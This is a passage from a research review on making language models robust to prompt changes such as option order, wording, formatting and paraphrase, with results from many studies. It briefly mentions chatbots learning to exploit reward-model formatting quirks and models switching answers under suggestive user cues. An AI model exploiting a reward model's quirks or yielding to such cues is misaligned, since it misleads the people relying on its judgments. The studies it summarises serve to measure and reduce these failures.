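Consistency can also rise while accuracy falls. On ARC-Challenge, changing only the letters gave the highest consistency of the three tests, but accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 89.3% when both changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 32.1% to 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the higher consistency on four-option questions may come from how consistency is measured. A model guessing at random would average about 53% consistency over four versions of a question but about 36% over 24. If the letter test used just the four rotations of the letters, its consistency scores would be inflated relative to the 24-ordering test.

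The researchers report separate letter and order tests only for the trained model, and the appendix figures for the untrained model come from the ordinary test. The PreferenceBench result therefore shows that fragility remained after training, but not that training moved it from one feature to another.

The trained model can still be roughly compared with the untrained one, which scored 70.3% on PreferenceBench in the ordinary layout when it reasoned before answering. The trained model scored 74.9% when only the letters changed and 74.2% when only the order changed. Unless the untrained model scores higher when the letters are out of sequence, training improved accuracy in those layouts too. The same holds on four of the other six benchmarks.

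The exceptions are GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The untrained model scored only 24.5% on GPQA, so a score of 22.0% is only slightly worse. Training is more likely to have hurt performance on ARC-Challenge, because the trained model's scores of 80.7% and 80.9% are both below the untrained model's 84.6%. But the untrained model might have lost as much accuracy from the odd layouts.

The researchers also reworded the instructions and found that the trained model's preference for particular letters stayed about as small as before. The training may have transferred to this new kind of change, but the new instructions could also have helped because, unlike the original ones, they told the model to remain unbiased about order and labels. The researchers didn't test the untrained model with the new wording.

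Results with A to D may not carry over to other labels either. Zong and colleagues compared how reordering affected an untrained Llama-2-13B under different labels. The pattern of its answers was similar for capital and lowercase letters (correlation of 0.76) but much less so for capitals and Roman numerals (0.36).

### Distilling an average over orderings

Another way to remove order effects is to run a model on every ordering and average the probabilities it gives each option. The average can't depend on the original order, but four options require 24 runs. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) trained small "student" models to reproduce this average in a single run. They measured order sensitivity as the average distance between a model's probabilities under two orderings, from 0 (identical) to 1.

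This worked well for judging which of two summaries was more coherent. The 11-billion-parameter teacher, FlanT5-11B, scored 61.6% with a sensitivity of 0.42 when it saw the summaries in one order, and 68.9% when averaged over both orders. A student with 330 million parameters scored 65.1% with a sensitivity of 0.04.

Reading comprehension exams were harder. One student of the same size had a sensitivity of only 0.09 but an accuracy of 26.9%, barely above chance. It had learned to give similar answers whatever the order of the options, without learning to answer the questions. When Liusie and colleagues also gave it one of the teacher's answers from a single ordering, its accuracy rose to 68.0%, but its sensitivity rose to 0.25 because that answer carried part of the teacher's order bias.

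Liusie and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that learning to ignore option order on one task transfers to others. FlanT5-11B had trained on a wide range of tasks, including multiple-choice exams, and its sensitivity to order was 0.10 on the reading exams, far below the 0.42 for comparing summaries. They suggest that it had learned to ignore order only in tasks like those it trained on. However, the 3-billion-parameter version had the same kind of training, and its sensitivity on the summaries was only 0.20. They trained and tested their own student models on the same kind of task, so that experiment can't show whether the learning transfers.

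A trained model's consistency can differ even between similar tasks. For comparison, the PA-GRPO researchers applied PIF, a method that trains a model not to attach wrong answers to any letter, to Llama. The model's consistency was 84.6% on MT-Bench but 37.1% on PreferenceBench, although both ask for a choice between two responses.

### Models that cannot see the order

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, gets information about word order in two ways. Each word has a code for its position, and each word can draw only on the words before it. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) removed both sources of information about the order of the answer options, a technique they call set-based prompting.

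Every option starts from the same position number, and no option can draw on another. If the question fills positions 1 to 8, then "hen house" and "mountains" both start at 9. The text after the options can draw on all of them through a weighted sum of contributions from each word. Reordering the terms doesn't change the sum, so the output is provably the same for every ordering of the options. Khan and L's layout for Laya uses the same idea.

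McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied this method to existing models without retraining them. On MMLU, the accuracy of Llama 2 models was within or above the middle half of their scores across the 24 ordinary orderings of the options. Llama 3's accuracy was only about as high as on its worst ordering. The unfamiliar input may have hurt its performance, and the model also has less information when its processing of each option can't use the others.

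Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in the set-based format. The usual loss, which raises the probability of the right answer, made accuracy worse. They had more success with

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - n_{\max})\big)$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer, $n_{\max}$ is that of the most probable wrong answer, and $m$ is the margin required between them. This raised accuracy on MMLU and on two benchmarks left out of training, CSQA and ARC. On CSQA, the trained model did better than the original would have done if it had always received the more helpful of two orderings.

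A copy trained with the same loss on ordinary prompts did worse in the set-based format, so practice on exam questions doesn't explain the whole gain. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 12.66 to 12.76. This suggests the training did little harm to general language ability, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the model answers reworded questions any better.

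*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) applied a similar design to five small models, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of the ordinary versions on randomly ordered options. Its proof assumes exact arithmetic, but on real hardware rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, so the models had to run at higher precision.

These designs also require leaving out the option letters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put each option in quotation marks instead. Numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee, because numbers imply an order. The guarantee doesn't cover the letter changes that caused problems on PreferenceBench. It also doesn't cover an option such as "both A and B", whose meaning depends on what the letters stand for.

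### What a guaranteed invariance buys

A guarantee covers every ordering of every question, including questions unlike any in training. Fine-tuning on all orderings didn't achieve this for Zong and colleagues' model. When a model compares two job applicants, for example, a guarantee prevents it from favoring an applicant for being listed first. But it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the better applicant, or that it would choose the same one if the applications were reworded.

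A model's answers can become more consistent across option orders without any improvement in the model itself. In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to rearrange the options before the model receives them. The network puts the options in the same final order regardless of their original order. With Llama-2-7B, the share of MMLU questions answered correctly in every ordering rose from 8.7% to 39.4%, almost equal to the ordinary accuracy of 39.5%. Llama still had its order bias, and the network had learned to exploit it by moving right answers to the positions where Llama did best.

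Sorting the options alphabetically would give the same guarantee without any training, but it would turn some changes of wording into changes of order. In the fox question, "hen house" would come third. If a tester replaced it with "chicken coop", the right answer would move to first place, and a model with a position bias might change its answer. The model would still pass every test of shuffled options, but its order bias would show up as sensitivity to wording. Jiao and colleagues' network also sets the order based on the text of the question and options, so rewording could have the same effect. Set-based prompting avoids this problem because the model never receives an order for the options.

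## Language models trained on varied wording and formatting

A developer who wants a model to ignore differences in wording has to train it on a sample of prompts and hope the effect extends to the rest. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) strictly tested whether it does, using both new wordings and tasks absent from training.

The four fine-tuned models were Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. All four started as base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The 48 training datasets covered question answering, sentiment, summarisation, topic classification and paraphrase detection. The 11 test datasets covered other tasks, such as language inference and choosing the more plausible continuation of a story.

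Each dataset came with several templates, which are fixed texts with gaps for the details of an example. In one test example, someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and the two possible causes are that the couple behind were whispering or that a tall person was sitting in front. One template puts the question about the most plausible cause before the options, another puts the options first, and a third presents the task as an exercise. The templates therefore mix several perturbation families, including rewording, layout and option order.

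A model updates its parameters after each batch of training examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of filling these batches.

| Method | Contents of a batch |
|---|---|
| Single | Examples in the one template chosen for their dataset |
| All shuffled | Examples and templates mixed at random |
| All in one batch | Every template of the same example together |
| One at a time | Examples that share one template |

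### Gains on the worst template

They scored written answers with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the expected answer appears in the right order. The next table averages the scores on the worst template of each of the 11 test datasets. PPCL and CoIN add a term to the training loss to make the model treat different templates alike.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
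|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| Single, five passes | 0.354 | 0.242 | – | – |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Varied templates clearly helped three of the four models. On Llama3.2-1B, the one-at-a-time method raised the worst score from 0.210 to 0.363. Training for about as many steps on single-template data, in five passes, raised it only to 0.242. Extra training explains about a fifth of that gain, and about a third of the equivalent gain on Qwen3-0.6B.

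On Llama3.1-8B, most of the methods lowered the worst score, but the average across templates barely changed. Sadrieh and Štefánik point out that this model already did well with one template and almost all its improvement came in the first 1,000 steps. That explains why it had little to gain, but not why its worst score fell by six points with shuffled templates. Their significance tests compare individual training runs, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

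Sadrieh and Štefánik report that, even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance. Averaging their raw scores over the four models gives a gap of about 56% of the average score for the single-template baseline and 40% to 47% for the other methods, so the top of their range seems to come from the baseline. The most successful method reduced the absolute gap by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.24.

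A model's Rouge-L score depends both on choosing the right answer and on writing it in the expected form. Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested the choice alone, by checking which possible answer the model assigned the highest probability. On this test, the one-at-a-time method raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 40.3% to 41.8%, and the gap between its best and worst templates widened slightly. On Qwen3-0.6B, the gain on the worst template disappeared.

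Much of the improvement on difficult templates therefore probably came from writing usable answers rather than choosing better ones. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because ranking only requires the right option to score slightly higher than the others, which can hide large changes in what the model writes. The ranking scores also left little room for differences, since the averages were between 47% and 59% and guessing would give about 42%. But a model can learn to reply with one of the listed options without understanding the question any better.

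### Two losses that reward agreement

Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), a form of consistency training from 2024, adds the ordinary loss on each of two versions of a prompt to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers to them. Sadrieh and Štefánik weighted all three terms equally. Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), also from 2024, trains the network's internal activity to be more similar for differently worded versions of the same example and less similar for different examples with the same instruction. In principle, the second aim should also discourage overstability. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) note in *Flip-Flop Consistency* that CoIN originally improved accuracy by 2.5% on average under unfamiliar perturbations, including typos.

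In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, neither method reliably beat simply mixing templates, although CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B and the highest worst-case score on Llama3.1-8B. CoIN might have done better with more tuning, because the researchers tuned only its learning rate and took its other settings from the original work.

To find out why the extra losses helped so little, they measured what each loss was supposed to change. For PPCL, this was the divergence between the model's probabilities under different templates. The table gives this divergence just before the answer begins, and lower values mean more agreement. The transfer ratios here are calculated from reductions in divergence instead of test scores.

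| Model | Trained tasks, single → one at a time | Unseen tasks, single → one at a time | Transfer ratio, one at a time | Transfer ratio, PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.109 → 0.033 | 0.070 → 0.080 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.126 → 0.032 | 0.096 → 0.077 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.114 → 0.026 | 0.085 → 0.064 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.145 → 0.061 | 0.090 → 0.071 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

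On trained tasks, mixing templates cut disagreement by more than half, and PPCL reduced it slightly further on three of the four models. At most a quarter of that reduction carried over to unseen tasks, and on Llama3.2-1B, disagreement on unseen tasks increased. The tests on trained tasks used new examples in familiar templates, while those on unseen tasks also used new templates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a new task from that of new wording.

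CoIN failed in a different way. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the network's activity was for the same example in two templates than for two different examples. At the end of the answer, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN, even on unseen tasks, and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, CoIN's lead was only about 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and the best mixture of templates did better than CoIN on the Llama models.

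CoIN applies its loss to the answer, after the network has already processed the correct response. That response probably helps the network recognise that two prompts contain the same example, but it isn't available when the model has to answer a question itself. Training therefore met its objective, but at a point in the text where this did little to help the model answer.

### Templates that pull in different directions

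Sadrieh and Štefánik also examined each template's gradients, which determine the direction and size of the change to each parameter during training. For 57% of parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 64% in Llama3.1-8B, at least two templates produced gradients of opposite sign. Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that these gradients cancel when all the templates are in one batch, and that giving each template its own batch avoids the problem.

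Those percentages make the conflict look more severe than it is. If the gradients from five templates were unrelated, at least two would have opposite signs on 94% of parameters. The actual gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Averaging them reduced their size by only 18% to 20%.

The scores don't fit the explanation very well either. On both small models, the all-in-one-batch method had a higher worst score than the one-at-a-time method, and it scored lower mainly on the best template. Separate batches also don't remove the conflict, since one update can still undo part of the previous one.

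In Llama3.1-8B, conflict was about 23 points lower in the last layer than in the first. One would expect this if early layers respond to the particular wording and later layers work more with the content the templates share.

### Majority votes as labels

Hejabi and colleagues reported much better transfer with a method that uses no correct answers in its training loss. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on one dataset at a time. They used the same 11 datasets that Sadrieh and Štefánik kept for testing.

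The model ranks the possible answers under each of 4 to 15 templates. If more than half the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the label, and training raises its probability under every template. If there is no majority, the method skips the example. The method also averages the model's probabilities under the few templates that support the majority most confidently, and pulls the probabilities under the other templates towards that average.

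Suppose five of eight templates lead the model to blame the tall person for the blocked view and three lead it to blame the whispering couple. The tall person becomes the label, and training pushes the model to give that answer on the other three templates too. Hejabi and colleagues measure agreement as the chance that the model gives the same answer on two randomly chosen templates. Before training, that chance is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (8 × 7), or 46%.

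Across the 11 datasets, agreement rose by 11.6 points on average. F1, a classification score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9, and the standard deviation of F1 across templates fell from 10.0 to 6.8. Most of the benefit came from the majority labels, which raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4 without the extra pull towards confident templates. Swarm distillation, an older method that pulls every template towards the average of all templates, including those that work badly, slightly reduced agreement.

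A majority vote can help only if the model is already usually right. The majority-vote labels had an F1 of 93 on COPA, the dataset with the cinema question, but only 1 on WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. On WiC, training raised agreement by two points while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Hejabi and colleagues also used correct answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the procedure was not entirely unsupervised.

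They then tested on new templates, using four language inference datasets. They trained on the first five templates, or on the first ten where a dataset had 15, and tested on the last five. F1 and agreement generally improved as the number of training templates grew, though there was a slight dip on one dataset at ten.

Hejabi and colleagues also trained a model on each of eight datasets and tested it on the other ten. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairs and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. The same eight models had gained 12.5 and 15.2 points on the datasets they were trained on, so the gains on other datasets were about 60% as large for F1 and 50% as large for agreement. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers left out three datasets on which training had gone badly.

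A large gain on the training dataset didn't mean a large gain on other datasets. Training on HellaSwag, a set of sentence completions, raised F1 by 35 points on HellaSwag but by under 3 on the others, while training on COPA raised it by 9 points on COPA and by nearly 12 on the others.

Hejabi and colleagues also looked at the network's activity just before it answered. After training, activity for the same example in different templates was more similar on 10 of the 11 datasets. A network could achieve this by ignoring differences between examples, so they checked whether examples with different answers remained distinct. The examples did remain distinct on RTE, an inference dataset. The average distance between examples and the centre of their answer group fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between the groups' centres rose from 0.028 to 0.032.

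However, more similar activity doesn't guarantee more consistent answers. On unseen tasks, the one-at-a-time method raised Sadrieh and Štefánik's similarity measure at the end of the prompt from 0.086 to 0.260 in Llama3.2-1B. But it also made the model's answer probabilities differ more between templates.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ most in what they compared their trained models with. Hejabi and colleagues used the untuned model, while Sadrieh and Štefánik used a model trained on a single template. Single-template training had already raised Llama3.2-1B's average score from 0.051 to 0.479, so every method would have looked highly successful against the untuned model. Hejabi and colleagues didn't train a model on majority labels with only one template, so some of their gain may come from practice with this kind of question. Khan and L's control showed how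 large that effect can be.

Their tests were also closer to the training. Three of the 11 datasets are successive rounds of the same inference benchmark, and in several others the task is to find the best completion of a sentence or story. Sadrieh and Štefánik removed all such tasks from training.

Training reduced sensitivity by more similar fractions in the two studies than their headline results suggest. It removed about a third of the variation between templates in Hejabi and colleagues' study, and up to a quarter of the gap between the best and worst templates in Sadrieh and Štefánik's. These are different measures, but both studies found a useful improvement, and in both most of the sensitivity remained.

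Differences in scoring and choice of model probably contributed too. Hejabi and colleagues ranked the possible answers, so their model couldn't lose points for writing an answer in the wrong form. It had also learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. Sadrieh and Štefánik's base models had to learn this during training, so they had more to learn from varied templates but were also more likely to fail on unfamiliar ones.

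### A skill learned from one template

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found that a skill trained with a single prompt template can still work when the prompt is reworded. They trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, such as the normal distribution. The requested distributions did vary, covering 24 kinds and 1,988 combinations of distribution and parameters.

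The error typically fell by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training. Baldelli and colleagues then reworded the request in four ways, and the trained models did better with their worst rewording than the untrained model did with its best.

Varied wording was probably unnecessary because the untrained models mainly had difficulty producing suitably random numbers, not reading the request. Under Alavi's additive rule, a feature that is the same in every training example also has no salience, because it can't help predict which answer is right. The model had to attend to the distribution and its parameters, which did vary.

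This is consistent with Sadrieh and Štefánik's results. After training on a single template, three of their four models also scored higher with their worst template than the untuned model did with its best (0.210 versus 0.089 for Llama3.2-1B). The models had gained an ability that carried over to other wordings, but their performance still varied widely with wording. Baldelli and colleagues' comparison likewise shows that the new skill carried over, but not that the models became less sensitive to wording.

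The skill also carried over to requests such as naming a random city, with eight of the 12 models giving significantly more varied answers. But many did worse on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest this may be because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning. Testing the models only on reworded random-number requests would not have revealed this decline.

### Punctuation and separators

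Punctuation changes might seem easier to train away than wording changes, because all the variants combine a few components. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied capital letters, separators, spacing and option labels. One format might begin with "Question:" and label the options A) and B), while another begins with "QUESTION-" and labels them 1. and 2. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

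Training on varied formats raised accuracy considerably, but it significantly reduced the spread on only one model, made no significant difference on six, and increased the spread on one. Adding a consistency loss like PPCL's gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone. The test questions were new, but the tasks and kinds of formatting were the same as in training, so even near transfer was mostly absent.

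Seleznyov and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with untuned models that received two worked examples in the same format as the question. They didn't fine-tune any model on a single format. Doing that might have increased the spread. If so, varying the formats would have prevented some of the increase, but this comparison wouldn't show it.

Results changed little when the models were tested on new combinations of familiar components, but the models had hardly any robustness to carry over. Models trained on a separate collection of instructions, instead of the 52 tasks, were less accurate than the untuned models. Most of the original accuracy gain evidently came from practice on the tasks themselves.

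Batch calibration, a simple correction that requires no training, worked better. It averages the log-probability the model gives each possible answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. If a format biases a model toward "yes" on every question, this removes the bias. The correction significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models, which suggests that much of the sensitivity was a general bias toward certain answers. But it relies on the right answers being fairly evenly balanced, and it did badly when 90% of them were the same.

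Seleznyov and colleagues also confirmed that models look more stable when they rank possible answers than when they write their own. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 1.5 points when the model ranked answers and about 16 points when it wrote them.

Stronger models had much less sensitivity to remove. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues tested 132,000 prompt variants and also found that higher average performance went with lower variance.

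### Typos and rewording in programming tasks

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested whether training on one kind of perturbation helps with others. They altered the written instructions for programming tasks by changing characters (mostly with typos), words (mostly with synonyms) or whole sentences (through back-translation or a change of tense). They report all the combinations for one model, StarCoderBase-1B. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on its first attempt.

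| Test instructions | Untuned | Trained on unaltered text | Trained on characters | Trained on words | Trained on sentences | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Characters changed | 2.3 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Words changed | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentences changed | 3.4 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

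Training on character changes improved results on those changes by 1.3 points compared with training on unaltered text, but lowered results by 3.2 points when words changed and 2.3 points when sentences changed. The transfer ratio is about −2, but the gain is only about two of the 161 problems, so the exact ratio means little. Results on unaltered instructions also fell by 3.4 points, which suggests that this training weakened the model generally rather than making it more fragile to rewording.

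Training on all three kinds avoided most of these losses. The resulting model scored 2.3 points higher than the model trained on unaltered text when characters were changed, and about the same on the other altered instructions. Since it was trained on every kind of change in the test, its results don't show far transfer.

Most of the apparent robustness came from ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over six versions of five code models, fine-tuning on unaltered text raised the share of altered problems solved from 6.2% to 26.3%, while fine-tuning on altered text raised it to 26.8%. The untuned models did so badly even after changes of tense that misunderstanding the instructions seems unlikely to fully explain their low scores.

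The study's main measure of robustness, relative degradation, can also make a weaker model look better. It is the fall in score caused by a perturbation, divided by the score on unaltered instructions. For word changes, relative degradation was 3.5% in the model trained on those changes and 13.6% in the model trained on unaltered text. Yet the model trained on unaltered text solved more of the altered problems, 18.4% compared with 16.5%. The model trained on word changes had a smaller fall mainly because it started from a lower score.

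Some edits may have changed the task. One original instruction was to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The edited version was to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean every pair. The worked examples in the prompt still showed the original meaning, so a model could solve the problem by relying more on them and less on the instruction.

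## Reward models and biased prompts: training on one change, testing on others

Some of the largest reported gains on changes not used in training come from a *reward model*, a network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train reward models on human ratings and use them to train chatbots or to choose among several responses. If the score depends on layout, a chatbot trained on it can learn to produce layouts that score well.

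RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these examples in 28 ways, from typos and paraphrases to writing the prompt in a simple cipher. In RewardBench's maths questions, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one leading model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Labelling every line of correct code "bad" and every line of faulty code "good" lowered another model's accuracy from 96% to 10%.

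### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model on rated conversations. Llama-3-70B paraphrased each response, and training minimised the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $\tilde y$ its paraphrase and $s$ the human rating. The weight $\alpha$ was 10. A standard model trained with only the first term served as a comparison.

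On ordinary chat, transformations other than paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.9 points and the penalised model's by 8.3. The penalised model also had a smaller drop on harder chat examples (8.9 points, compared with 17.1), safety (5.8, compared with 9.1) and reasoning, which covers maths and code (16.6, compared with 21.9). Some of these transformations, such as translating a text into Spanish and back, are close to paraphrasing, but others are very different, so the improvement looks like far transfer.

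But like relative degradation in the programming tests, this drop shrinks when a model gets worse at the original examples. The next table separates the two effects for all the transformations combined.

| Category | Original examples | Transformed examples | Share of the smaller cost due to better transformed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% (−3.1) | 78.3% → 82.6% (+4.3) | 58% |
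| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% (−4.2) | 54.1% → 57.7% (+3.6) | 46% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% (−5.7) | 75.3% → 73.1% (−2.2) | none |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% (−1.7) | 65.9% → 69.1% (+3.2) | 65% |

The penalised model was three to four points more accurate on transformed examples in three categories. In safety, it was less accurate on both original and transformed examples, and the gap between them narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety accuracy fell because the training conversations contained no safety examples. However, accuracy on transformed reasoning examples rose even though, as they point out, the conversations contained no maths or code either.

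Wu and colleagues trust accuracy on transformed examples more, because high scores on the originals may partly reflect artifacts such as the boxed answers. Alavi's theory also predicts some loss of ordinary accuracy when training removes useful shortcuts. However, reasoning lost the least accuracy, even though it is the category with the known formatting artifact. The penalty may also have made the model worse at separating responses that differ in small but important ways, which would hurt most on the hard chat examples and on safety.

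### Why paraphrases might help with other changes

Subtracting each reported cost from the original accuracy gives a rough accuracy for paraphrases and for everything else.

| Category | Paraphrases | Other transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.6% → 89.1% | 77.7% → 82.2% |
| Hard chat | 64.0% → 60.0% | 53.5% → 57.5% |
| Safety | 72.8% → 75.0% | 75.5% → 73.1% |

In both chat categories, training on paraphrases helped with other changes but barely improved accuracy on paraphrases or made it worse. A transfer ratio would be meaningless here because it would divide by a gain that is close to zero or negative. The penalty seems to have made scores less sensitive to surface changes in general, which helps most where those changes had done the most damage. If the model had instead become good at paraphrases and then extended that skill, accuracy on paraphrases should have clearly improved.

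Paraphrasing suits this purpose because it changes vocabulary, word order, punctuation and length at once. In Alavi's terms, paraphrasing has wide coverage, whereas shuffling answer options covers only their position.

The strength of the penalty probably matters too. Wu and colleagues also trained a model by targeted augmentation, giving each paraphrase the original's rating. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores for a response and its paraphrase, the augmentation loss is

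$$(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2 = 2\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}-s\Big)^2+\frac12(a-b)^2$$

so augmentation already penalises disagreement, but with a weight of only one half. Suppose the human rating is 3. Scores of 2.6 and 3.4 give an augmentation loss of 0.32, and so do two scores of 2.6. With the explicit penalty, the first pair costs 6.56 and the second only 0.16.

Both methods used the same paraphrases. The explicit penalty gave higher accuracy on transformed examples in every category, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and lower accuracy on the originals, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Putting more weight on agreement therefore improved robustness but reduced accuracy on the originals.

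A penalty on scores also applies when a paraphrase shifts a score without changing which response wins. Alavi's search for shortcuts similarly benefited from measuring log-odds instead of changed answers. Using a continuous measure can't be the whole explanation, because the consistency losses that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested also acted on continuous quantities and carried over poorly to new tasks. A reward model has an easier problem in this respect because its task, scoring responses, is the same in every test.

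### Choosing responses with the trained model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the penalised model was more useful. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 responses, and they selected the one the reward model scored highest. This is a demanding test because it tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. In a second test, they fine-tuned the chatbot on responses chosen this way.

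Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the penalised model's results to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. Such judges often favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. The penalised model then won 57% to 58% of the time when picking responses directly and 52% after fine-tuning. With only 100 to 250 pairs per test, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split.

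This is better evidence of a real improvement than the smaller drop in accuracy, because it doesn't depend on the 28 transformations. But the judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own style. Wu and colleagues made this comparison only with the standard model, not with the one trained by augmentation.

### Scoring robots

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, applied a similar penalty to models that score a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5 using recordings. One model gave the same recording a 1 when the task was worded "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 when it was worded "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

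Their main measure is the share of recordings that get a failing score (1 or 2) under one description and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. For GPT-5.1 this was 15% when synonyms replaced words, 20% when the sentence structure changed, and 30% when a description of actions became a description of the goal, or the reverse. The penalty is the variance of the scores across equivalent descriptions:

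$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{g_k\in G(\tau)}\big[R_\theta(\tau,g_k)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the recording, $G(\tau)$ is the set of descriptions, and $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the right score. With two descriptions, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their scores, so the variance term extends Wu and colleagues' penalty to larger sets.

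| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Actions or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with the penalty | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| RoboReward-4B, trained on robot scores | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Training also reduced the average error from about 1 point to between 0.24 and 0.37, so the model didn't become consistent by giving every recording the same score. But much of the improvement may come from learning to score robots rather than from the penalty, and Jeung and colleagues report no version of Qwen trained without it. The nearest comparison is RoboReward-4B, an existing model of the same size, which had fewer contradictions than the trained Qwen on synonyms and only slightly more on the other two kinds of rewriting.

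All the tests used paraphrases, so they can't show far transfer. They suggest that contradictions matter in practice. Across 11 models choosing the best of 20 recordings, the more often a model contradicted itself, the worse its choices were, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of that correlation could reflect general ability, since models that judge robots well may also contradict themselves less.

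### One misleading cue against eight others

The clearest evidence of far transfer in a chatbot comes from training against misleading text in prompts. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions with an ordinary prompt, then added a cue such as "I think the answer is B" and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The suggested option was chosen at random, so it was sometimes right.

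Half of the 10,000 training examples included step-by-step reasoning. Chua and colleagues added another 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. A control model had the same amount of training on its own responses, but without the cue.

They tested both models on different benchmarks, with the trained cue and eight others. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and response order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

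| Cue | Before | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks the right answer in examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
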